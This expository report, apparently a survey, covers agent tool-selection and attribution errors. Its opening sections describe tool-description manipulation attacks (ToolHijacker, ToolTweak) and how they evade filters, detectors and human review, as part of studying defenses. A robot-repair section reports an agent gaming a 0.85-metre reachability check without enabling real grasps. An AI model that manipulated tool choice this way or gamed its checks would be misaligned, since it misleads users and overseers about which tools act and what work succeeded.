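Many defenses look for instructions hidden in data. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to follow instructions only from the trusted part of its prompt. ToolHijacker still succeeded 87% to nearly 100% of the time against models with this training. Shi and colleagues explain that ToolHijacker's tool descriptions contain no obvious foreign instruction for the model to ignore. The model also can't ignore the descriptions themselves, because it needs them to choose a tool.

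Another defense measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. Perplexity filters caught at most three of the seven ToolHijacker entries in each library. In tests of ToolTweak, manipulated descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, so a filter that removed them would also remove a lot of ordinary text. The manipulated descriptions were also much longer, and Sneh and colleagues suggest a classifier that uses both length and perplexity. An attacker who knew about such a classifier could write shorter descriptions.

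Dai and colleagues tested five detectors on their natural-looking tool descriptions, and none flagged more than 6.4% of them. One of the detectors, a language model, caught 79% to 85% of ToolHijacker's descriptions but none of the natural-looking ones. They also tried a detector of hidden instructions, but it flagged every honest description as malicious because a description of what a tool does already reads somewhat like an instruction.

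People did no better at spotting the attacks. Twenty participants ranked descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). The natural-looking attacks averaged 4.00 and honest descriptions averaged 4.03. A group this small could miss a slight difference, but these results give little reason to rely on users to catch an attack by reading the description before they approve a call.

All these checks examine only the text. A false claim that a tool is accurate looks the same as a true one, so a filter can detect it only by comparing the description with the tool.

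### Changing what the model reads

Platforms can rewrite tool descriptions in neutral language before the model sees them. This reduced the share of selections going to ToolTweak's manipulated tool from 82% to 49% on DeepSeek Chat, but only from 74% to 63% on gpt-oss-20B. When the attacker planned for the rewriting, the shares rose to 60% and 68%. The defense didn't change the tools' names, which also influence the choice. False claims can also survive the rewriting, and a model has to process every description.

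Wang improved results by removing the sales text and listing capabilities and limits in separate fields. When the praised tool's numeric limit was too small, this raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 89% to 100%. In a separate exploratory test, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points for four of five models. A warning in the prompt that some tools were commercial partners clearly helped only one of the five. Fields and labels are easy to add, but someone has to check that they are accurate.

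A registry that admits only approved suppliers could do this checking. It would also need to bind each tool to a verified supplier, so that an attacker could not impersonate a trusted tool by copying its name. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that a model's caution cannot replace these controls. Approval must also cover later changes, because a supplier may be able to edit a description after the user has accepted the tool. Inspecting the code is difficult. Hu and colleagues found that existing scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones, and scanners that read source code cannot inspect a tool that runs only on its supplier's server.

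The most direct defense is to describe tools by what they do instead of what their suppliers claim. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates each description from the tool's code, runs the tool on test tasks, and removes claims that the results contradict. With Gemini 3 Flash, this cost $0.013 and took 26 seconds per tool. Across 52 tools, the new descriptions raised task success from 84.1% to an average of 87.7% and increased the cost of completing tasks by 0.3%.

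In a further test, an agent chose between a tool and a worse version of it, both with generated descriptions. Random choice would pick the worse version 50% of the time. The agent picked it 19% of the time when that version lacked one feature, 15% when it lacked two, and 42% when it lacked only security checks. The generated descriptions apparently conveyed missing features much better than missing security checks.

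An attacker can also adapt by changing names inside the code. Over 15 rounds, the altered tool's share ranged from 45% to 67%, with no upward trend. The effect is much weaker than that of attacks on supplier-written text, although an attacker who kept the best version might retain some advantage. The method also needs access to the code, and the tests excluded servers that were remote or required a paid account.

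### When the task succeeds anyway

A planted tool can do what the user asked while also causing harm, so tracking only completed tasks can miss the attack. Hu and colleagues built 5,727 test cases by adding malicious functions to real tools, a technique that can preserve a tool's advertised behavior. If an honest tool and a planted one both complete 95% of requests, the success rate stays at 95% even when manipulation moves 90% of the calls to the planted tool.

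This isn't a selection error in the usual sense, because the chosen tool worked. The selector may have correctly applied its rule to a false description, as with the Cruise software that located the impact on the wrong side. The failure shows only if the choice is also judged on who supplied the tool, what it cost and what else it did.

The same gap can occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe an agent that had to put a sum into a spreadsheet. One tool checked formulas for safety before writing them, but its description was too brief to make this clear. The agent instead chose a general writing tool, which put the formula in the right cell without checking it.

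A record of the agent's calls therefore needs more than the tool's name and the result.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The server that supplied the tool | Whether a tool with a familiar name came from the wrong supplier |
| Every tool the model saw, in order | Which alternatives it had, and whether position could explain the choice |
| Each description as it stood at the time | Whether a supplier changed the text after approval |
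| The first call, before any errors or retries | What the model preferred before a failure forced it to switch |
| The files, accounts and network connections the tool used | Harmful actions that the returned message left out |

Anbiaee and colleagues used the server's identifier to tell tools apart in their logs because the honest and planted tools could have the same displayed name. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* recorded the order of the tools and included a condition in which every tool worked immediately, so that the first call would show which tool the model preferred.

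An uneven pattern of calls is a reason to investigate. If a model chose at random among five equivalent tools, a particular tool would get more than 30 of 100 calls less than 1% of the time. But a tool may also be picked more often because it comes first in the list or suits the requests better. An auditor with a full record can rerun the same requests with neutral descriptions and a shuffled list. If most of the tool's excess calls disappear, its description or position probably caused them.

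## The GPT-5 model router at launch

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, several models shared the name, and a router chose which one answered each message. Part of the router stopped working that day. Users got worse answers, usually could not tell which model had written them, and had no record that would let them rerun the router's choices.

### Choosing between a fast model and a reasoning model

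OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model that spends longer on harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* calls them gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. The router chose between them using four inputs:

- the type of conversation
- its complexity
- whether it needed tools
- what the user asked for, as in "think hard about this"

When a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version replaced each model, so the same question could get a weaker answer later in the day for a reason unrelated to its difficulty.

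OpenAI kept training the router on three signals: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two can miss mistakes, because a user who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to switch models or prefer another answer. Correctness is a better signal, but measuring it requires knowing the right answer. OpenAI did not explain how it combined these signals, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details the company kept private.

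Published routers give some idea of what a router like GPT-5's computes. *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads a query and predicts how well each available model would answer it. It was trained on comparisons in which a language model judged which of two models had done better. The router rules out any model that another beats on both predicted quality and cost, then chooses among the rest according to how the operator weights the two.

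### The outage and the other complaints

On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for "a chunk of the day" on the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber." His post, reproduced in Willison (2025), does not give the exact length of the outage or the number of queries affected. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reports that some queries that should have reached the reasoning model did not.

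Altman also wrote that OpenAI was adjusting the "decision boundary", the point at which the router treats a query as hard enough for the reasoning model. This adjustment was separate from the switcher repair and was meant to improve the router's choices, not just restore them.

Many complaints were about things other than routing. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reports that the biggest complaint in a public question session with OpenAI's staff was the loss of GPT-4o, the previous default model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users found GPT-5 too reserved, so the company made it warmer on August 15.

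Complaints about wrong answers are harder to trace to a cause. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. The outage could have sent the problem to the fast model, but a working router might also have classified it as easy and sent it there, or the reasoning model might have made the mistake. The router could not have caused errors for developers who called gpt-5-thinking directly through OpenAI's API.

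The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. No public evidence settles this. Outsiders can't tell whether a router sends hard requests to a cheaper model because it was set to save money or because it underestimates their difficulty.

### What the average hides

To illustrate what such an outage could do, suppose one query in five needs reasoning. On these queries, the fast model is right 40% of the time and the reasoning model 80%. Both are right 95% of the time on the rest.

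A router that sends 90% of hard queries to the reasoning model gets 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 76% + 0.8 × 95% = 91.2%. If the router fails and sends every query to the fast model, overall accuracy falls to 84.0%, and accuracy on hard queries falls from 76% to 40%.

The effect on a particular user depends on what that person asks.

| Share of the user's queries that are hard | Accuracy with the router working | Accuracy with every query sent to the fast model |
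|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| 80% | 79.8% | 51.0% |

Someone who mostly asks for recipes would hardly notice the outage, but someone checking proofs would receive wrong answers about half the time. If the outage lasted a third of the day and traffic was steady, the day's overall accuracy would be 88.8%, only 2.4 points below normal.

The example also separates the router's errors from the models' errors. A perfect router would score 92.0%, so the working router's selection errors lower the score by only 0.8 points. The other 8 points are lost to the models' own failures, which better routing could not prevent. During the outage, selection errors lowered the score by 8 points, as much as the models' failures did.

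### Moving the decision boundary

Suppose the router gives each query a difficulty score. Scores for easy queries and for hard queries are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and hard queries score two units higher on average. The router sends every query that scores above the boundary to the reasoning model.

| Hard queries sent to the reasoning model | Easy queries sent there | Share of all queries sent there | Overall accuracy |
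|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 12% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 24% | 37% | 91.2% |
| 99% | 63% | 70% | 91.9% |

Lowering the boundary to catch the last few hard queries nearly doubles the use of the reasoning model and gains less than one point of accuracy. Most of the extra queries are easy, and the reasoning model takes longer to answer them but is no more likely to be right. Moving the boundary only trades one kind of error for the other, so to reduce both, the router has to get better at telling hard queries from easy ones.

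### How a router can settle on one model

A router that misjudges difficulty can end up using one model for everything, even if its predictions are right on average. In the example, the reasoning model improves accuracy by 40 points on hard queries and 0 on easy ones, for an average gain of 8 points. A router that can't tell hard queries from easy ones predicts an 8-point gain for every query. It always picks the fast model if the operator treats the extra cost of reasoning as equivalent to 10 points of accuracy, and always picks the reasoning model if the cost is equivalent to 5.

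Some ability to judge difficulty may not be enough for the router to choose well. Suppose it predicts that the reasoning model would gain 15 points on hard queries and 6.25 on easy ones, which still averages 8. If using the reasoning model carries a 20-point penalty, the router never uses it, even though the actual gain would be 40 points on every hard query.

Training on users' reactions can make this worse. If the router learns only from the answers users see, sending a query to the fast model doesn't show it how the reasoning model would have answered. The option-critic agents that settled on a bad option had the same problem. People may also prefer a quick answer to a better one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company shortened some reasoning settings in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses. If preference ratings reflect impatience, a router trained on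 them will favor the fast model even where it is less accurate.

### From a router to a slider

OpenAI gradually gave the choice back to users, as its release notes record.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| August 12, 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking for GPT-5 |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Auto still routes queries, but the fast model can now do some reasoning itself |
| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for the free plan and Go, the cheapest subscription |
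| March 17, 2026 | Automatic switching becomes a setting that paying users can turn off |
| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching ends for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety |

OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives a commercial reason. The router had reportedly hurt the number of daily active users, even though free users' use of reasoning models had risen from less than 1% to 7% in four months. The Decoder, citing WIRED, suggests that most people did not want to wait. The rise to 7% shows that the router got more people to use reasoning, but not whether it chose the right queries for reasoning.

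At launch, OpenAI said it planned to merge the fast and reasoning abilities into one model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the merged model for Plus and Pro users a year later, along with a slider for how long the model thinks. Users still have to set the slider, and a user who leaves it on the fastest setting for a hard problem makes the same kind of selection error as the broken switcher. This mistake may be common, since few free users used reasoning before the router arrived.

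After GPT-6 arrived in October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told Plus and Pro users that writing "think harder" would no longer change the thinking level. According to the newest version of that page, OpenAI still offers Business customers a setting for automatic extra thinking. Reaching a usage limit can still switch a user to another model.

Routing for safety has lasted longer. In September 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, announced a test that could send sensitive or emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. The system decided message by message, according to the announcement, which Willison quotes. At first, conversations showing acute distress went to reasoning models. On October 3, OpenAI reported that an improved GPT-5 Instant handled them as well as the reasoning models did, and began sending them to that model for faster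 answers.

If that report is right, the choice between the two models no longer affects how well ChatGPT responds to someone in distress. Improving a skill can make selection errors less harmful without improving the selector. In the hypothetical example, raising the fast model's accuracy on hard queries from 40% to 70% would reduce the accuracy lost in the outage from 7.2 points to 1.8.

### What outsiders could check

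A user can't infer much about the router from one wrong answer. In the example with a working router, 8.8% of answers are wrong. Easy queries account for 4.0 points of this and the reasoning model's mistakes on hard queries for another 3.6. Only 1.2 points, or about one in seven wrong answers, come from hard queries sent to the fast model.

Outsiders could still have detected an outage by asking hard questions with known answers. On 20 such questions, the router in the example would get about 15 right when working and 8 when broken. Treating any score below 12 as an outage would give a false alarm 3% of the time and miss a real outage 6% of the time. A similarly reliable test using an ordinary mix of questions would need more than 200.

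Paying users could also test the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking themselves and comparing its answers with those they got through the router. One pair of answers would prove little, since either model might do better on a second try. Free users could not select GPT-5 Thinking at launch.

Altman promised on August 8 to make it clearer which model was answering. Within days, The Decoder reported that users could see the model's name by hovering over the Regenerate button. Seeing the name makes an outage much easier to detect, because nobody has to grade the answers. If a working router independently sends each hard query to the reasoning model 90% of the time, the chance that five in a row go to the fast model is one in 100,000.

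Other clues are less reliable. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users have to think to ask. A visible record of reasoning shows that the model did some, but the record can be missing even when it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT did not always display brief reasoning when the fast model passed a request to the reasoning model.

Users also can't tell from a model's name how long it was allowed to think. When OpenAI shortened some reasoning settings on January 10, 2026, it accidentally shortened the Extended setting for GPT-5.2 Thinking too, and did not restore it until February 4. For those 25 days, users who chose Extended got less reasoning under the same model name.

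## Robots that look for the cause of their own failures

A robot that repairs its own skills has to work out which component caused each failure, or it may change the wrong one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) described SayCan, an early Google system in which a language model chose skills for a one-armed kitchen robot. SayCan could not diagnose its own failures, but the researchers scored its plans separately from their execution, which helped them tell which of the two had failed.

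### How SayCan chose a skill

At each step, SayCan calculated two numbers for every skill. One was the probability that the language model gave to the skill's description as the next step in carrying out the instruction. The other was the estimated chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. SayCan multiplied the two and ran the skill with the highest product.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If the robot's chances of succeeding at these skills are 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

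The main test used 101 instructions. Human raters judged whether the chosen skills were right for each instruction and whether the robot carried it out.

| Test | Correct plan | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the skills were trained | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Drawer tasks, added later | 100% | 33% |

Assuming every wrong plan led to failure, planning caused 16 of the 26 failures per hundred instructions in the mock kitchen and 19 of the 40 in the real one. Planning was almost as reliable in the real kitchen, but execution failures rose from 10 to 21 per hundred. In the drawer tasks, every failure was an execution error, often because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it completely.

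Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of errors to the language model and 35% to the estimates of success. Both are part of the selector, so this breakdown apparently covers only planning errors. On long tasks, the language model often stopped too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. Removing the estimates still lowered the share of correct plans from 84% to 67%.

Some of these estimates were very crude. The researchers set the chance of successfully placing an object to 1.0, because they expected the language model to call this skill only after a pickup. But the language model's record listed the skills that the robot had run, not whether they had worked. After a failed grasp, SayCan could therefore try to deliver an object that the robot wasn't holding.

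### A fridge task that failed 486 times

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that tried to diagnose and repair its own skills. (This Wang did not write *Advertising to Agents*.) In each of 123 rounds, a simulated robot attempted household tasks, an evaluator judged every step, and a coding agent tried to fix the skills that had failed. A change took effect only if it passed tests in simulation. People were allowed to repair the evaluator and the tests, but not to write robot skills.

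The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps. The robot failed in all 486 completed runs, although 57 of the agent's changes passed their tests. Of these, 51 were to perception, the first step of every task. The robot also never completed a task that involved a cabinet. It completed a simpler sink task in 14 of 230 runs, but in nine of those an intermediate step had failed. In most of the sink successes, the robot let go of the object and it happened to fall into the sink.

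The system attributed each failure to the step where it appeared. For example, if the arm stopped short of a jar, the evaluator reported "no grasp contact". The report was accurate, but it led the agent to work on the grasp instead of the arm's motion, which had caused the failure. In other cases, the arm couldn't reach its target because the robot had parked in the wrong place two steps earlier. As a result, the agent sometimes spent many rounds repairing the wrong skills.

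The agent did better when the evaluator described the failure correctly. The condiments started out of view, and the robot had no skill for finding them. The evaluator at first reported only that the robot had located the wrong object, which made this coverage gap look like an execution error, so the agent changed how the robot ranked the objects it could see. After people corrected the evaluator to report that the target was out of every camera's view, the agent requested a model for choosing where to look, found a bug in it and built a search skill. By round 16, the robot was searching for targets it couldn't see.

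Another coverage gap was that the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top. The agent tried to make up for this with geometric rules, and the skill grew to more than 3,000 lines of code without becoming reliable. Wang tried a small vision-language model on four recorded images, and it identified the top shelf in all of them. The system later installed several models of this kind, but none of the robot's skills ever called them, so by then the problem was at least partly one of selection.

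The system's memory also contained false diagnoses. For much of the experiment, the system treated many of the agent's requests for new models as code changes, found that they did not help the robot, and recorded them as failed attempts. The agent later declined 15 times to work on one problem because its records showed it had already made the request. People made 113 repairs to the evaluator, the tests and other supporting software, about twice the number of accepted skill changes. The agent had been the first to point out several of the faults they repaired, when explaining why it would not change a skill.

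### Reaching a step and finishing after it

Even a real improvement to one skill may have little effect on the whole task. Let pⱼ be the probability that step j succeeds once the robot has completed all the earlier steps, and let m be the number of steps. If a repair raises pⱼ by Δpⱼ and changes nothing else, Wang's formula for the gain in task success is

ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

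The first bracket is the chance of reaching step j, and the last is the chance of finishing the task afterward. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the steps do not have to be independent. But the formula assumes that the repair leaves the later probabilities unchanged, which would be false if, for example, a new grasp held a jar more reliably but made it harder to place.

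Suppose a task has fifteen steps that each succeed 90% of the time, so the robot completes it 20.6% of the time. Raising the success rate of step ten to 95% adds

0.9⁹ × 0.05 × 0.9⁵ = 0.387 × 0.05 × 0.590 = 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points.

In this example, the same improvement to any other step would also add 1.1 points. But the agent gets much less evidence about the later steps because many runs fail before reaching them.

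| Step | Runs out of 100 that reach it | Failures at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 39 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 23 | 2.3 |

An agent that learns from failures will see more than four times as many failures at the first step as at the last. Repairs to late steps are also harder to test. A standard statistical comparison needs about 435 trials of each version of a skill to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in its success rate from 90% to 95%. For step ten, this takes about 1,120 runs of the whole task with each version, because many runs fail before reaching that step.

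The shortage was much worse in the fridge task. From round 66 onward, 57% of runs failed at the first step, and only about two of 224 runs (0.9%) got through the first five steps and provided any evidence about step six. When the system tested a new grasp in round 60, five of the six new test cases failed before the grasp began. In round 118, an improved grasp passed its tests, including one on a task that the agent had never seen, but none of the next 60 runs completed a task.

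### Checking whether a step could have worked

As a remedy, Wang proposes judging each step by what it could have achieved from where it started. Before blaming the arm's motion, the evaluator would try to reach the target itself from the same position. If it also failed, it would blame the step that had positioned the robot. This resembles oracle substitution for a single skill but, unlike an oracle, the evaluator may plan its motion poorly and wrongly blame the robot's position.

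An earlier reachability check in the same system did harm because the agent optimized its approach skill to pass the check instead of to prepare for the next step. For many rounds, the evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was within 0.85 meters of the base of the arm. The skill passed this check 276 times at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 meters, but the robot couldn't complete the grasps that followed.

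To get more evidence about late steps, Wang suggests starting some tests just before the step under repair. In the fifteen-step example, this would cut the number of runs needed to test step ten from about 1,120 to 435 for each version. The starting states would have to resemble those that earlier skills leave behind.

Wang did not test either remedy. The study was also a single long experiment in one simulated kitchen, and the agent's model and the tests changed during it. The study gives detailed examples of misdirected repairs but cannot show how much progress the agent lost because of them.

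### Feedback on each skill

A controlled experiment from November 2026 gives stronger evidence that the way a failure is described affects the repair. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had Claude Opus 5 revise robot programs for five simulated tasks. For each task, the agent started from the same program and received the same instructions in every condition. Only the report on the training runs differed:

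- The per-episode report described the scene at the start and end of a run.
- The per-motion report described the result of each movement.
- The per-skill report described the result of each named step in the program, including steps that involved no movement, such as estimating an object's position.

The table shows how often the revised programs succeeded on layouts that the agent had not used for training.

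| Task | Per episode | Per motion | Per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a wrench on a hook | 7% | 45% | 90% |
| Drop syringes into a disposal box | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Fit a gear so that it meshes | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| Insert a USB-C plug | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Route a cable | 17% | 0% | 27% |
| Average | 25% | 36% | 52% |

In the wrench task, the robot missed because it had misjudged the position of the ring at the end of the wrench in an earlier step. With the per-episode report, the agent kept rewriting the final reach. The per-motion report helped somewhat, but it left out the position estimate because nothing had moved. The per-skill report included the estimate, so the agent could find and correct the error. The sequence of steps was sound, and the fault was an execution error in perception.

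More detail did not always help. Describing only the start and end worked best in the syringe task, where the final scene often made the problem obvious, for example when a syringe lay across the opening of the box. The small advantage of per-motion feedback in the gear task means little, because programs usually solved either all ten test layouts or none.

The 90% result also depended on how the report described positions. All three reports gave the positions of important parts relative to one another, such as the distance from the ring to the hook. When a per-skill report gave only positions in the room and simple relations such as contact, success in the wrench task was 25%. An agent can therefore fail to work out what coordinates mean for the task even when it has all the ones it needs.

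Some models also made much better use of the same kind of feedback. In a separate comparison, four models wrote initial programs that succeeded 43% to 45% of the time. After two rounds of per-skill feedback, Claude Opus 5 reached 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64%, but GPT-6 Astra reached only 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 only 46%. Chen and colleagues conclude that writing a plausible program and repairing it are different abilities.

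### Finding the first error that mattered

People can also trace failures to their causes. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model planner that sent instructions to a vision-language-action model. The action model succeeded in 80% of single-skill tasks, but the full system completed only 19 of 100 runs across 20 simulated kitchen tasks of two to fifteen steps. If each step had succeeded independently 80% of the time, the system would have completed about 41 runs.

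Reviewers assigned one primary failure to each of the 81 failed runs, using this procedure:

1. Compare the intended result of each step with the video and the simulator's records, and mark any errors.
2. Exclude an error if the robot recovered from it within the next three planning attempts or corrected it later in the run.
3. From the remaining errors that prevented the task from being completed, choose the earliest.

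For example, if the robot failed to pick up a cup but tried to place it anyway, the primary failure was the grasp. If it picked up the cup on a second attempt but put it in the wrong place, the primary failure was the placement. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, diagnosed each failed run three times, and human reviewers checked its suggestions against the records.

To measure consistency, three reviewers independently classified 30 randomly chosen failures as planning, navigation or manipulation. All three agreed on 26. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86. The reviewers therefore applied the rules consistently, but they could still have agreed on the wrong cause.

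Of the 81 failures, the reviewers attributed 21.0% to planning, 25.9% to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 53.1% to manipulation. Many of the planning failures were selection errors, in which the robot had the skills it needed but the planner called them for the wrong object or at the wrong time. The navigation and manipulation failures, 79% of the total, were failures of execution under the study's categories.

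Eleven of the navigation failures are harder to classify. In these, the robot approached badly or stopped in a poor position for the next skill. The household robots failed in the same way when one skill did not leave the robot ready for the next. If these count as planner failures, because the planner should have noticed the problem and repositioned the robot, the planner's share of the failures rises from 21% to 35%.

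### What changed after the repairs

Wang and colleagues then tried to fix the failures without retraining the action model. They gave the planner example plans from demonstration videos and a searchable memory of earlier camera images. They also added tools for moving the robot's base, small corrections to the position of its hand, and a check on whether the robot was close enough to its target.

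With these additions, the system completed 47 of the same 100 runs. Success rose from 18% to 49% on new scenes, and from 5 to 13 of 20 trials on a real robot. Checking and adjusting the base position brought the largest single gain, 11 percentage points. The gains from the other additions were too small to be clear individually.

| Outcome of the 100 runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 19 | 47 |
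| Planning failure | 17 | 1 |
| Navigation or base-position failure | 21 | 5 |
| Manipulation failure | 43 | 47 |

These repairs also help check the reviewers' labels. Of the 15 failed runs that succeeded with the base adjustment, reviewers had labeled 11 as navigation or base-position failures. Of the 10 that succeeded with the hand corrections, they had labeled 9 as manipulation failures. The labels were less predictive for the two planning aids, where reviewers had labeled 9 of the 15 newly successful runs as planning failures. This is reasonable evidence that the labels usually identified a real obstacle, although a repair can also help at other stages of a task.

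Fixing one problem often exposed another. Of the 17 original planning failures, nine became successes, but six became manipulation failures. Another six runs that had originally failed at navigation now failed at manipulation. So the number of manipulation failures rose, even though the repairs fixed nine of the original 43.

Better planning alone would therefore prevent fewer failures than the share attributed to planning suggests. Even with every repair in place, only about half of the tasks that had failed because of planning were completed, and some of those may also have needed the repairs to navigation or manipulation. Measuring the effect of planning directly would require replacing only the planner with an oracle.

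## Separating selection errors from skill errors in agent records

People could trace the kitchen robot's failures by hand because there were only 81 failed runs, each with video and simulator records. Agents built on language models leave long written records, and researchers want other language models to read them. In this task, called failure attribution, a model reads the record of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The cause may be a selection error if the orchestrator is responsible, but a fault in a skill is more likely if the responsible agent was carrying out the orchestrator's instructions.

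Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, introduced this task for teams of agents. It contains 184 failed runs with labels agreed by human experts. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and 58 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialists. The best step-level accuracy in the first results was only about 14%, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026). Models named the right agent more often, in 51% to 54% of runs when they read the whole record at once, according to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

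### Why early errors are hard to find

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. Magentic-One produced 91 of the runs, Captain-Agent (which assembles a new team for each task) produced 85, and SWE-Agent produced 44. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but its planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

Three people who had experience building such systems labeled the runs independently, then discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. Before the discussions, they often disagreed about where a run went wrong, even though they had the full record. Their agreement was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step went wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

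TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the point where failure becomes inevitable. Suppose an orchestrator sends a question to the wrong agent, and a verifier then approves the agent's wrong answer. Correcting the orchestrator's choice would have prevented the failure, so the orchestrator is responsible by the usual definition. The verifier is responsible under TraceElephant's definition, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier approved the answer.

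By this definition, orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures, depending on the system. Agents that did concrete work, such as browsing the web or editing code, caused about half or more. These shares do not directly measure selection errors and skill errors, because an orchestrator can pick the right agent but divide the task badly, and a web agent also chooses which tool to use.

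Developers' own categories also don't separate selection errors from skill errors. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, sorted 944 problem reports, and the most common category, "Orchestration & Execution", combines the two.

The best method using only the records identified the right component in 66% of TraceElephant's failures and the right step in 30%. For Magentic-One, step-level accuracy was 8% for errors early in a run, 19% for middle ones and 52% for late ones. Accuracy was fairly stable across phases for the other two systems, so early errors are not always harder to find. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's long cycles of exploring and replanning hide early mistakes until something later visibly fails.

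Suppose a user asks for a figure that is in an attached spreadsheet, and the orchestrator sends the web agent to search for it. Nothing visibly goes wrong at that step, and the instruction is clear and plausible. Over the next twenty steps, the web agent opens irrelevant pages, gets error messages and finally returns the wrong number. The record contains many mistakes by the web agent and no obvious ones by the orchestrator. To recognize the selection error, a reader has to know that opening the spreadsheet would have worked, but the record does not show this because no agent opened it.

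Most of the TraceElephant results used GPT-4o, an old model, but newer models still have trouble finding where a failure began. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 270 failures by simulated robots and agents that operate computers. The best setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76 out of 100 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence but only 39 for locating the original error, so a diagnosis can cite real evidence and still name the wrong step.

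### What fuller records and replay add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it was shown. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of failure from the agents' outputs alone. They measured how much the missing information matters by removing parts of their own records.

| Information available | Right component | Right step |
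|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and agents' inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and replay | 67% | 33% |

An agent's inputs help separate selection errors from execution errors. If a web agent searched for the wrong year, its input shows whether the orchestrator gave it the wrong year or the web agent ignored the right one.

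Replay proposed up to three suspect steps, reran the system with a hint correcting each one, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This added only three percentage points, or about seven more correct steps among the 220 runs. Replay did not run the task to the end, so it could show that a correction helped locally but not that it would have made the whole run succeed.

### A rule for planners and executors in a loop

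Many failed runs end in a loop, with the planner issuing commands and another agent, the executor, returning bad results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, proposed a rule for these cases in February 2026. (Several of them also worked on TraceElephant.) Their method, CHIEF, works in three stages:

1. A language model divides the record into subtasks and builds a graph of which steps used which earlier results.
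2. The model writes success criteria for each subtask, then works backward to find subtasks, agents and steps that did not meet them.
3. For each suspect step, it checks whether the error came from earlier in the run and whether a later step corrected it.

The loop rule is part of the last stage. Under this rule, the planner is responsible if it keeps issuing essentially the same command despite repeated errors. If the planner makes sound changes, such as trying a different tool, and the results are still bad, the executor is responsible.

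In one of the paper's examples, a planner needs information about version 2 of something. The web agent reports that version 1 is out of date and supplies a link to version 2, but the planner keeps telling it to explore version 1, so the planner is responsible. In the other example, the planner asks for a 24-hour shop with self-service printing, and the web agent ignores the self-service requirement. The planner notices and restates the requirement, but the web agent makes a similar mistake again, so Wang and colleagues hold the web agent, as the executor, responsible.

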